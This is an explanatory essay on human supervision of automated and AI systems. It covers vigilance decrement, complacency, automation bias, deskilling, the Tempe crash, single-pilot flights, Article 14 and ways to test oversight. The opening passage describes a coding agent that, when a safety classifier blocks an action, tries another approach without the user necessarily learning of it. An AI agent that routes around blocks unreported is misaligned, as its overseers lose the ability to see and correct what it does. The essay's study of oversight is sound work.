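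Automated checks with human escalation come closest to the MASAI design. They depend on what happens at escalation, where the evidence is discouraging. In a third group of Yan's participants, an AI model reviewed the actions first. It allowed eight and escalated ten, including all seven that overreached. People then blocked only 53.9% of the overreaching actions. The model's detection was lost because the prompts asked the same neutral question as before and did not explain why the model had escalated the action.

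A better escalation would put a question to the user that only they can answer. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its classifier had missed. In most cases, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who said "clean up the PR" had not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. Users know what they meant, so they could answer a question such as "This will permanently replace your colleagues' version. Did you intend that?" without investigating the technical details. None of these studies tested whether such questions raise the detection rate.

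Claude Code now starts in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries another approach, and the user may never learn of the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user to approve actions. This saves the user's attention for sessions in which something may be wrong. But the user may have been away from the work for hours by then, and testers got this kind of prompt wrong 86% of the time.

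## Keeping supervisors attentive when they rarely need to act

A supervisor who spends two minutes of a four-hour shift answering a request has a utilisation of less than 1%. They have to spend the rest of the shift at the screen, ready for a fault that may never happen. The 70% ceiling on utilisation doesn't help them stay attentive, because it only limits how busy they can be.

### Bainbridge's argument

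Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about chemical plants and other process industries. Her argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify, which include the easy ones, and leave the rest to the operator.
2. The operator's remaining job is to watch the automation and take over when something unusual goes wrong.
3. Taking over requires practised control skills, knowledge of how the plant behaves and an up-to-date picture of what it is doing.
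4. People gain and keep all three by controlling the plant themselves, and automation removes most of that practice.
5. Therefore an operator whose automation rarely fails is poorly prepared when it does.

An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has spent months only watching may perform like a novice, and then can't tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own clumsy control. Operators of manual plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a person who suddenly has to take over from automation doesn't have that time.

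Watching is difficult too. The company installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, so the person can't check each one and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual.

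The argument is that automation may raise training costs, because an operator who intervenes once a year may need more training than one who intervenes every day. It doesn't prove that automation makes a plant more dangerous overall, since automation may prevent far more accidents than it causes. The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute, because simulators can replace some of the lost practice. Bainbridge recommended simulators but pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

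### What a long watch does to detection

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they began to miss them. *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (Mackworth, 1948) tested this with a pointer that moved around a blank clock face one step a second. The pointer jumped two steps at irregular intervals, twelve times in each half-hour, and participants had to press a key when it did. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and 26% to 28% in each of the next three. This fall in detection is called the vigilance decrement. Participants who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not show it.

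Bainbridge cited Mackworth's work to support her claim that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Her claim is stronger than his clock test supports, because participants still caught almost three-quarters of the signals in the second hour. However, the test produced a signal every two and a half minutes on average, far more often than most autonomous systems fail.

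*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) reviews evidence that watching is demanding, contrary to psychologists' long-held assumption that detection falls because the task is too undemanding to keep people alert. People who have just finished a vigilance task rate its workload as high on a NASA questionnaire and report more stress afterwards. Blood flow to the brain falls along with detection during the watch, but it doesn't fall when people look at the same display without having to find anything. Boredom may account for part of the high workload score, because the questionnaire includes frustration, but the blood-flow results are harder to explain as idleness.

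In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues had thirty people each supervise several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. The system required their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and they spent almost half of the time distracted. Even among the five best performers, four were distracted for more than a third of the session. The second-best performer scored only 1% below the best by switching regularly between the task and other things.

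This suggests that a supervisor doesn't always need to watch continuously. Someone who checks a group of drones every two minutes can supervise them well if each drone can hover safely for five minutes. Checking that rarely could be fatal in a test car, where the supervisor may have only a few seconds to intervene.

### When the automation is usually right

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had 24 people steer, manage fuel and watch engine gauges in a simple flight simulation. Automation corrected most of the gauge faults, and participants had to catch the ones it missed. For some people the automation's reliability stayed at either 87.5% or 56%. For others it switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

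People whose automation had constant reliability caught 33% of its failures, while those whose automation varied in reliability caught 82%. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, participants caught nearly all the failures, so they were able to see the faults. When they had several things to do, they shifted their attention away from the task that seemed not to need them. Researchers call this complacency.

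Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected in *Attention and Complacency* that the word "complacency" implies blame. If a gauge rarely needs attention, a sensible person looks at it rarely and will sometimes miss a failure. A researcher can call that person complacent only after establishing how often they should have looked. This matters for autonomous systems because an operator who tells supervisors to "monitor at all times" has set a standard without asking whether anyone could meet it alongside their other duties.

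Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) demonstrated two forms of it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Students monitored simulated flight instruments with or without a computer aid. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to report, while students with only the instruments responded to 97% of them. When the aid made a recommendation that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

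A recent trial found a similar effect with a language model. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose. One group saw correct advice from the model on every case, while the other saw advice with deliberate errors in three. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 85% in the first group and 73% in the second, even though all the doctors had been trained to use AI. The trial was small and used written cases, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens with real patients.

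#### The trade-off in the Onnasch meta-analysis

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They compared degrees of automation, from systems that only gather information to systems that also interpret it, choose an action and carry it out. With more automation, people performed better in routine operation and had a lower workload, but they understood the situation less well and coped worse when the automation failed. These harms were most likely to appear when the automation went beyond interpreting information and also chose the action.

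The benefit of adding automation depends on how often the automation fails and how much harm a failure does. Suppose it fails five times in 1,000 flights. A system with less automation produces 10 routine errors in those flights, and its supervisor mishandles one of the failures. A system with more automation produces 4 routine errors, but its supervisor mishandles three of the failures. The second system has fewer errors in total (7 instead of 11), but if a mishandled failure does ten times as much harm as a routine error, it does more harm (34 units instead of 20). An operator that has not yet had an automation failure would notice the drop in routine errors long before the added harm.

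### Four problems with different remedies

These effects can all end with a supervisor failing to prevent an accident, but they predict different things:

| Effect | What goes wrong | When it should appear | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | The person looks but misses rare signals | As the watch goes on, even without automation | Rest |
| Complacency | The person checks too seldom | After the automation has worked well for a while, mainly when other tasks compete | Fewer competing tasks |
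| Automation bias | The person trusts the machine's answer, or its silence, over other evidence | From the first decision, even in a rested person | Judging the case before seeing the machine's answer |
| Lost skill | The person notices the fault but handles it badly | After a long period with little practice | Practice |

Complacency and automation bias overlap. A person who misses a fault because the computer gave no warning could be showing either, and Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argued that both depend on where people direct their attention.

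Lost skill is the easiest of these problems to study separately, because researchers can test it in people who are fully alert. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and turned off some of the automation. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step in navigation and recognising instrument failures. These results support Bainbridge's fourth premise more strongly for thinking skills than for control skills.

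Using AI may make doctors worse at spotting problems without it. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on colonoscopies at four Polish centres, where doctors looked for growths that can turn into cancer. After the centres introduced AI that points out growths, doctors found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it, down from 28.4% before. The study wasn't randomised, so differences in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

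New staff may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without one. Bainbridge had the same worry in 1983, when most people who watched automated plants were still relying on their experience of running them by hand.

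### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at 45 mph, and an operator sat behind the wheel to intervene if necessary. The account in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows how little time she had:

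- The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and did not predict her path correctly.
- About six seconds before impact, the operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television programme.
- With 1.2 seconds left, the car determined that a collision was imminent and that it could no longer avoid it within its braking limits. Its designers had ruled out emergency braking merely to soften an impact, and relied on the operator instead.
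- The operator looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. However, she would have had to see the danger herself. The design relied on the operator to respond in an emergency, but drivers commonly need more than a second to react to something unexpected, so she would have been too late if she had waited for the car to recognise the emergency.

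The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and described it as a typical effect of automation complacency. The timing fits complacency better than the vigilance decrement, because the car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes and the operator had looked away for long periods throughout the trip. The investigators also ruled out tiredness, drugs and lack of experience.

Uber had removed several protections against this kind of lapse. During self-driving tests, it turned off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. Less than five months before the crash, it cut the crew from two people to one, while other companies, such as Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019). A camera recorded the operator, but managers rarely checked footage from earlier trips to see whether operators were watching the road. The NTSB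 listed this weak oversight and the lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors.

The decision to remove the second operator shows how a staffing calculation can go wrong. A new display had simplified monitoring, so one person could seem sufficient if the company considered only the workload. But the second operator had also been a check on whether the first was paying attention.

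### One pilot awake

European regulators face a similar decision about whether to let one airline pilot fly alone during the cruise on long flights while the other sleeps. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed this arrangement, called extended minimum-crew operations. European rules currently require two pilots on all jet airliners. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace research centres to find out whether the arrangement would be as safe.

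*Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of Sleep Inertia"* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the project's simulator experiments. Five crews began a simulated flight at 6 a.m. after sleeping for an average of 3.6 hours. Half an hour later, the first officer went to sleep in the cockpit and left the captain alone. For two crews, this rest period lasted the planned two and a half hours. For the other three, the experimenters ended it after 67 minutes by closing the destination airport, and a simulated engine fire followed three minutes later.

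Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone. After 90 minutes alone, the captains in the two crews that completed the full period had workload ratings that had fallen to the lowest point on a five-point scale and boredom ratings that had risen to six out of seven. Several captains thought they had briefly fallen asleep. One suggested that the pilot who had stayed awake might be a bigger problem in an emergency than the one who had just woken up.

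A staffing model based only on the workload scores would show these captains as having plenty of spare capacity. The scale measured how busy they were, whereas the questionnaire in the vigilance research also measures mental effort and frustration. Organisations that want to know whether a quiet job is wearing people down therefore have to ask about more than the pace of work.

The experiment is too small to show how common these problems would be. The researchers had planned for ten crews to complete both versions, but had only five, too few for statistical tests. The captains had slept badly and could not have the coffee or food they would normally use to stay alert. All five crews put out the fire, and those who had just woken a colleague carried out the urgent steps about as quickly as the others. In one crew, however, the first officer didn't feel fit to act, so the captain did both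 jobs and checked his own work.

The project's wider assessment, *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), depends less on these five crews and lists what a second pilot does without any special equipment. In an older simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague had become subtly incapacitated. No available instrument detects every form of incapacitation as well as a person does. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but if a pilot collapsed at a random moment, help would take an average of seven and a half minutes to arrive. The second pilot also catches mistakes. In one of the project's experiments, a lone pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and nobody corrected the mistake until the other pilot came back.

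A second pilot who is woken to help may think poorly for up to 35 minutes. A rule could make the pilot wait before taking part in decisions, but participants considered this unrealistic during an emergency. Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently show that flying with one pilot awake is as safe as flying with two.

EASA now wants "smart cockpit" technology developed and evaluated before anyone proposes flying with one pilot, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025). The agency does not expect to decide on new rules until the end of the decade, FlightGlobal reports in *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit*. ALPA, a pilots' union that campaigns to keep two pilots in the cockpit, warns in its *RCO Update* (2025) that pressure for smaller crews persists.

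Unlike Uber, EASA asked what the second person contributed before agreeing to remove one. Aircraft manufacturers also have to show that one pilot is as safe as two, whereas Arizona had no safety-focused approval process that would have required Uber to justify its decision.

### How far laboratory results apply to real work

Critics have long complained that laboratory vigilance tasks are nothing like a real job, because participants are often untrained students, the signals are meaningless, and missing one has no consequences. Peter Hancock (2013) went further in *In Search of Vigilance*, arguing that experimenters largely create the vigilance decrement by forcing people to do a dull task in a way nobody would choose.

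A trial in English breast screening gives the critics some support. Two readers normally examine each batch of mammograms in the same order, so if both tire, they are more likely to miss cancers in the same women. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) reversed the second reader's order for about half of 1.2 million women. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of the women in that group and 0.87% in the other. Detection also did not fall over the course of a batch, so the new order had no decline to offset.

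But mammogram readers make an active decision about every image, and they can set their own pace and take breaks. Their work is more like reviewing a stream of an AI agent's actions than watching a drone that needs no input. Even for reviewing an agent's actions, the evidence is mixed, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught a smaller share of dangerous commands after 50 prompts.

Researchers also disagree about the trade-off that Onnasch and colleagues found. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported no such trade-off among licensed nuclear operators tested in a realistic control room. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment hadn't properly tested what happens when automation fails, which is when the trade-off should appear. If they are right, the nuclear study shows only that skilled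 crews cope well while the automation works.

The rarity of events causes people to miss them more reliably than long watches do. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. Wolfe and colleagues later found that newly trained airport screeners also missed more targets when targets were rare. A supervisor of a reliable system faces this problem from the start of a shift, and a break won't remove it.

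### Which countermeasures work

Laboratory evidence directly supports shorter watches, but the benefit is limited. In the clock test, participants missed an average of 24% of signals over two hours and 16% in the first half-hour. Replacing the watcher every half-hour would therefore prevent about a third of the misses, but it would double the number of people needed unless they could do other useful work between watches. European aviation security rules normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray images, followed by at least ten minutes away from them, even though this can require more staff.

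Rotation can also leave a supervisor without the background to judge a problem. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating supervisors of AI agents to protect their attention, based on other research, but don't test the idea. If an incoming supervisor needs 15 minutes to catch up, as Bainbridge's plant operators did, each half-hour watch takes 45 minutes of staff time, not counting rest. Rotation suits jobs such as checking luggage, where each event makes sense by itself. It suits a long software project less well because understanding an agent's next action may require knowing what it did three hours earlier.

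Planted events, such as false images of weapons in luggage scans, make rare targets appear more often. In the laboratory, Wolfe and colleagues reduced missed targets by giving people short bursts of frequent targets with immediate feedback. Bainbridge warned against making the automation itself fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Planting a test image does not change the real system, but it takes up the supervisor's time and may mainly teach people to recognise the planted images.

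Supervisors have good reason to practise manual control, but there is little evidence about how much practice is enough. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or a simulator where that is impractical. The results from the 747 simulator suggest that pilots should also practise finding their position and diagnosing failures, since those skills had faded most. For a supervisor of AI coding agents, the equivalent might be fixing some bugs without the agent. None of the studies described here shows that this would make the supervisor better at catching an agent's mistakes.

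Driver monitoring can keep a person's eyes on the road, which would have addressed the immediate problem in Tempe. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and began to monitor operators' attention in real time. But a camera that detects distraction can't identify a driver who is watching closely and expects the automation to cope. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a very reliable self-driving car on a test track, with reminders if they looked away or let go of the wheel. At the end, the car failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Twenty-one people (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it, having expected the car to steer around it.

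Adaptive automation changes how much the machine does, either on a schedule or in response to the person's performance. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) used a flight simulation like the one in the complacency experiment and returned the engine gauges to manual control for ten minutes partway through. Participants caught more of the automation's later failures than those who had automation throughout. This result is encouraging because the manual period helps with attention as well as practice. The method would be hard to apply to a person supervising 20 delivery drones, who can't fly each of them by hand for ten minutes. Handovers also introduce their own risk.

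Some dangers develop too quickly for any of these measures to help. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge advised providing a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and not building the process if that is impossible and the consequences would be unacceptable. Uber made a change of this kind after the crash by keeping the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking available during self-driving tests.

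## Testing whether human supervision works

Rest breaks, driver monitoring and planted events are meant to help supervisors notice failures. To find out whether these measures work in a particular control room, the operator has to test its supervisors together with the system they supervise. It also has to decide what the test must show, and European law is one starting point for that decision.

### What supervisors must be able to do

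The EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as hiring and credit scoring software, so that people can oversee them effectively, although the EU has postponed this duty. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a supervisor must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
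- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The article sets no minimum share of failures a supervisor must catch. A company could tick off every item with a training course, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, even if its supervisors rarely pressed the button in time.

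Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare this kind of checklist with an empirical test, in which supervisors monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect and correct its errors. A checklist takes few resources, but supervision that doesn't work may still pass it. A test produces evidence of whether supervision works, but it requires people trained in behavioural research, and its results may not apply to another workplace. They suggest using a checklist and adding a test wherever the checklist leaves the answer unclear.

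Article 14 also mixes precise requirements with vague ones, as Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out. An inspector can easily check for a stop button, but the article doesn't define how well a supervisor must understand the system. They propose four conditions that a supervisor has to meet to be effective. The failures in this table are invented examples from a drone control room:

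| Condition | What the supervisor needs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to change what the system does, or its effects | The stop command reaches the drone after it has landed |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise the risk and choose a remedy | The screen shows the battery level but not the child on the landing pad |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | The shift is so dull that the supervisor's mind wanders |
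| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk | A bonus for punctual deliveries discourages the supervisor from stopping a flight |

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens. A supervisor whose stop button is broken can't be effective and can't fairly be blamed. Little in Article 14 corresponds to the fourth condition, because the law deals with actions more than motives.

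The four conditions help explain why supervision fails, but Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines supervision as effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. A test should therefore measure whether supervisors prevent harm, and use the conditions to find out why they sometimes don't.

### Planting faults

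Suppose a delivery company wants to know whether one person can supervise eight drones. It could proceed as follows:

1. **Define the failures that the supervisor must catch.** These might include a drone that descends towards a person and one that drifts off course without reporting a fault. The company also decides in advance what counts as catching them. Pressing the stop button after the drone has hit someone does not.
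2. **Plant the failures at a realistic rate.** A simulator can mix them with ordinary flights, so that nobody is in danger.
3. **Run full-length shifts.** The people who will do the job take part, with their usual breaks and other duties. A 20-minute session can't reveal a decline in the third hour.
4. **Record detection, false alarms and response time.** A false alarm here means that the supervisor stops a flight that was fine. If a failure leaves 15 seconds to act, the company needs to know how often supervisors act within 15 seconds, which an average response time can hide.
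5. **Repeat the test at higher load.** The company adds drones, or makes several ask for help at once, until performance falls below the level it has promised.

The company should also run the same scenarios without a supervisor. If supervisors prevent nine crashes but cause four by ordering unnecessary emergency landings, the net benefit is five fewer crashes.

When a supervisor fails to act on a fault, the company can use Gaube and colleagues' preconditions to trace the reason. The information may not have been on the screen, or the supervisor may have overlooked it, misread it, or understood it but lacked the means or authority to act. Better training would help a supervisor who misread the screen, but not one whose screen never showed the danger.

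The realistic fault rate in step 2 is the hardest part to achieve. If a supervisor would normally meet a dangerous failure once in 50 shifts, planting 60 faults at that rate would take 3,000 shifts. Thirty supervisors who each work five shifts a week would need 20 weeks. With one fault in every shift, the company could finish in 60 shifts, but people miss fewer targets when targets are common, so the result would probably be too favourable. The company could instead give many people one fault each, as Anthropic did in its planted-fault test of coding agent users. This would give a good estimate of the average detection rate but couldn't show whether a particular supervisor is reliable.

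People may also be more careful in a simulator because they know they are being tested. The company can reduce this effect by occasionally showing simulated faults during real shifts, as long as responding to them can't disturb a real flight.

### Measuring the load

To interpret what happens in step 5, the company needs some measure of how hard the supervisors are working. Each of the common ones leaves something out:

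| Measure | How it works | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX, a questionnaire | People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance | Strain that an observer can't see, including the effort of watching | Short peaks in a long shift; differences in how people use the scales |
| Secondary task | People press a button whenever a light comes on while they supervise | Spare attention, since slower responses suggest there is less of it | The effect of the extra task, which can distract busy people or keep bored ones alert |
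| Eye measures | Cameras track gaze and pupil size | Where people look and, roughly, how hard they are thinking | Whether they understand what they see; pupils also react to light |
| Heart measures | A sensor records heart rate and the variation between beats | Physical signs of effort or stress | The cause, which may be coffee or a walk down the corridor |
| Utilisation | Software logs the time people spend on requests | How much of the shift the requests fill | The effort of watching between requests, and how hard each request is |

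These measures are more informative together. If utilisation is 20% but the NASA-TLX score is high, the strain probably comes from watching, and cutting the number of requests would do little to relieve it. If utilisation is 80% and the score is low, most requests may be routine confirmations that the company could automate.

Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite laboratory research that estimated workload with better than 90% accuracy by combining several measures from body sensors. They consider such sensors impractical for submarine crews and propose using the vessel's own data instead. For example, their system would rate the load as high if the crew was tracking more than 15 other vessels or had made at least three manoeuvres in the past hour. It would then hold back minor cybersecurity alerts, unless the submarine's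 outside connections made a real attack more likely. They have not yet tested whether this data predicts how well a crew reviews alerts.

No workload measure can replace the detection rate. A supervisor may feel relaxed and have plenty of spare time because they have stopped checking.

### What a detection rate means

If the supervisors caught 54 of the 60 planted faults, or 90%, the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) would run from about 80% to 95%. The supervisors could plausibly be missing as many as one fault in five or as few as one in 20. If the company had promised the certifier a detection rate of at least 85%, it could not use this result to show that it had met that rate. It could if the supervisors caught 216 of 240 faults, also 90%, because the interval would narrow to about 86% to 93%.

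This calculation treats the 60 faults as independent. If ten supervisors each saw six, nine might have caught all of theirs and the tenth none. The average would still be 90%, but on one shift in ten the drones would in effect have no supervisor. The company should therefore report the results for each person as well as the total.

The detection rate also can't show how often a reviewer is right to reject something. Consider a person who reviews an AI agent's actions, of which one in 1,000 is dangerous. The reviewer catches 90% of the dangerous actions and wrongly rejects 5% of the harmless ones. Among 100,000 actions, 100 are dangerous and the reviewer rejects 90 of them. The reviewer also rejects 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so

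share of rejections that are right = 90 ÷ (90 + 4,995) ≈ 2%

This reviewer is still useful, because only ten of the 94,915 approved actions are dangerous, or about one in 9,500, compared with one in 1,000 before review. But the reviewer stops more than 55 harmless actions for every dangerous one, and the people whose work is interrupted will probably complain. In a test where one action in ten was dangerous, two-thirds of the same reviewer's rejections would be correct. A company that reported only that figure would greatly overstate how often rejections are correct in daily work.

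Automated alarms have the same problem. Conklin and colleagues cite a survey by the security company Vectra AI in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and considered 83% of them false. People who get that many false alarms have good reason to start ignoring them, and may then ignore a real one.

#### Ability and willingness to object

A reviewer can raise the detection rate simply by rejecting more. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates this from real skill. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell errors from correct output. Response bias is how readily the person reports an error when the evidence is uncertain. A common measure of sensitivity is

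*d*′ = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For the reviewer above, *d*′ is 1.28 − (−1.64), or about 2.9. Under the theory's standard assumptions, three reviewers with exactly this sensitivity could produce very different results on the same 100,000 actions:

| Readiness to reject | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Harmless actions rejected | Share of rejections that are right |
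|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 73% | 1% | 999 | 7% |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | 4,995 | 2% |
| High | 98% | 20% | 19,980 | 0.5% |

The distinction helps a company work out what to change. Suppose detection falls from 90% to 73% when the workload doubles. If false alarms have also dropped, from 5% to 1%, the reviewers can tell dangerous actions from harmless ones as well as before but have become more reluctant to object, perhaps because each objection delays the queue, so changing the incentives might help. If false alarms have stayed at 5%, *d*′ has fallen to about 2.2, and the reviewers probably need more time or better information.

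Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. They argue that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, in which they include unfair decisions as well as inaccurate ones. Features of the task, the system and the person can affect both sensitivity and bias. For example, a clearer display might improve sensitivity, while having to justify every override in writing might make people more reluctant to object.

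Unfairness is harder to score because someone first has to choose a standard. For example, a hiring program might reject a woman who took three years off to raise children. The rejection may be fair if fairness means treating applicants with the same career history the same way, but it may be part of an unfair pattern if fairness means rejecting men and women at similar rates. A reviewer who objects has caught an error under the second standard but raised a false alarm under the first. The reviewer might also need to see hundreds of decisions to notice the pattern.

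### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that oversight rules can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on algorithms in government. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, while others emphasise human discretion or call for "meaningful" human input. In his view, all of them assume that people can correct the algorithm, but most of the evidence suggests that people can't do so reliably. People follow bad advice and override good advice. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate.

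If people can't correct the algorithm, the rule leaves the algorithm's risks in place while falsely reassuring people that they have been dealt with. Green's main example is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that allowed judges to consider a program's prediction of whether a defendant would be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the prediction. Green objects that the prediction has no purpose if it isn't allowed to change sentences, and that if it is allowed to, the court was relying on judges to correct the program's errors without evidence that they could.

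Oversight rules also shift blame onto human operators. When Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the technology blamed the investigators. According to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the people who chose to adopt the system more responsible than the officers who trusted it.

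He would require an agency that wants to use an algorithm to justify using it at all and to show by experiment that people can oversee it. The experiments would start with members of the public in a laboratory and then move to the professionals who would do the job. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the system went into use, and the agency would keep monitoring the oversight afterwards. Without such evidence, regulators should assume that the oversight doesn't work.

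Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed and that critics shouldn't dismiss oversight before anyone has defined what makes it effective. Green himself cites an evaluation of child welfare software in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the software's mistakes.

Green's evidence is weaker against supervisors who can compare the machine's output with something they can see, because much of it concerns predictions. A judge can't check a prediction about the next two years, but a drone supervisor with a good camera can see whether somebody is standing on the landing pad.

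Supervisors who miss some dangerous actions can still prevent a lot of harm, as the reviewer with a 90% detection rate does. This doesn't fully answer Green's concern that officials approve systems based on oversight that nobody has measured. If a certifier approves a system expecting supervisors to catch 90% of its dangerous actions, and they catch only 14%, more than eight times as many get through as the certifier expected.

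Langer and colleagues warn in their article on compliance that testing human supervision takes a lot of resources and that nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. Unclear standards are already hardest on small companies without compliance departments. Someone also has to judge whether each test was good enough, which adds to the certifier's work. But a regulator can limit this burden by requiring full tests only for systems whose approval depends on a person catching dangerous failures.

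These replies weaken Green's general pessimism more than his demand for evidence. If supervision works in some settings and fails in others, a regulator needs a test to tell them apart. Green also points out that testing supervisors cannot fix a system whose purpose violates people's rights, because a supervisor who corrects all its mistakes only makes it more effective.

### Recent studies of oversight design

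*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops, each with three people, in which experts in psychology and computer science checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as concentrating on borderline answers or looking for points the AI tended to award unjustly. Some preferred the tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade.

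Participants wanted a clearly defined role, insight into how the AI graded, a meaningful contribution, and contact with other supervisors. Faas and colleagues drew 12 considerations for designing an oversight screen from these wishes. They did not set out to measure whether such a screen would help people catch more errors. Satisfaction may help people stay motivated, but the tests they find easy and enjoyable aren't necessarily the ones with the worst mistakes.

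Supervisors may also get worse at catching errors as they become used to a helpful system. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his own experiments on different forms of AI assistance. People relied more on the AI over time when it gave them direct answers than when it supported their own reasoning. When it later gave wrong answers, those who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors. The article doesn't give the size of the effect, so an operator can't use it to estimate how many faults supervisors will catch after a year. The finding is still a reason to repeat a planted-fault test after several months, because new supervisors may do better than they will once they trust the system.

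Spatola also cites a Stanford analysis of why explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance. Explanations help mainly when checking them is easier than doing the task unaided, and when people have a reason to check. A three-page explanation of why a drone chose its landing site would fail the first condition, while a photograph of the site with the obstacles marked might meet it.

None of these studies measures how detection changes as the same supervisors take on more work, so an operator that wants to set the number of drones per person still has to run step 5 itself.

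### Warning signs between tests

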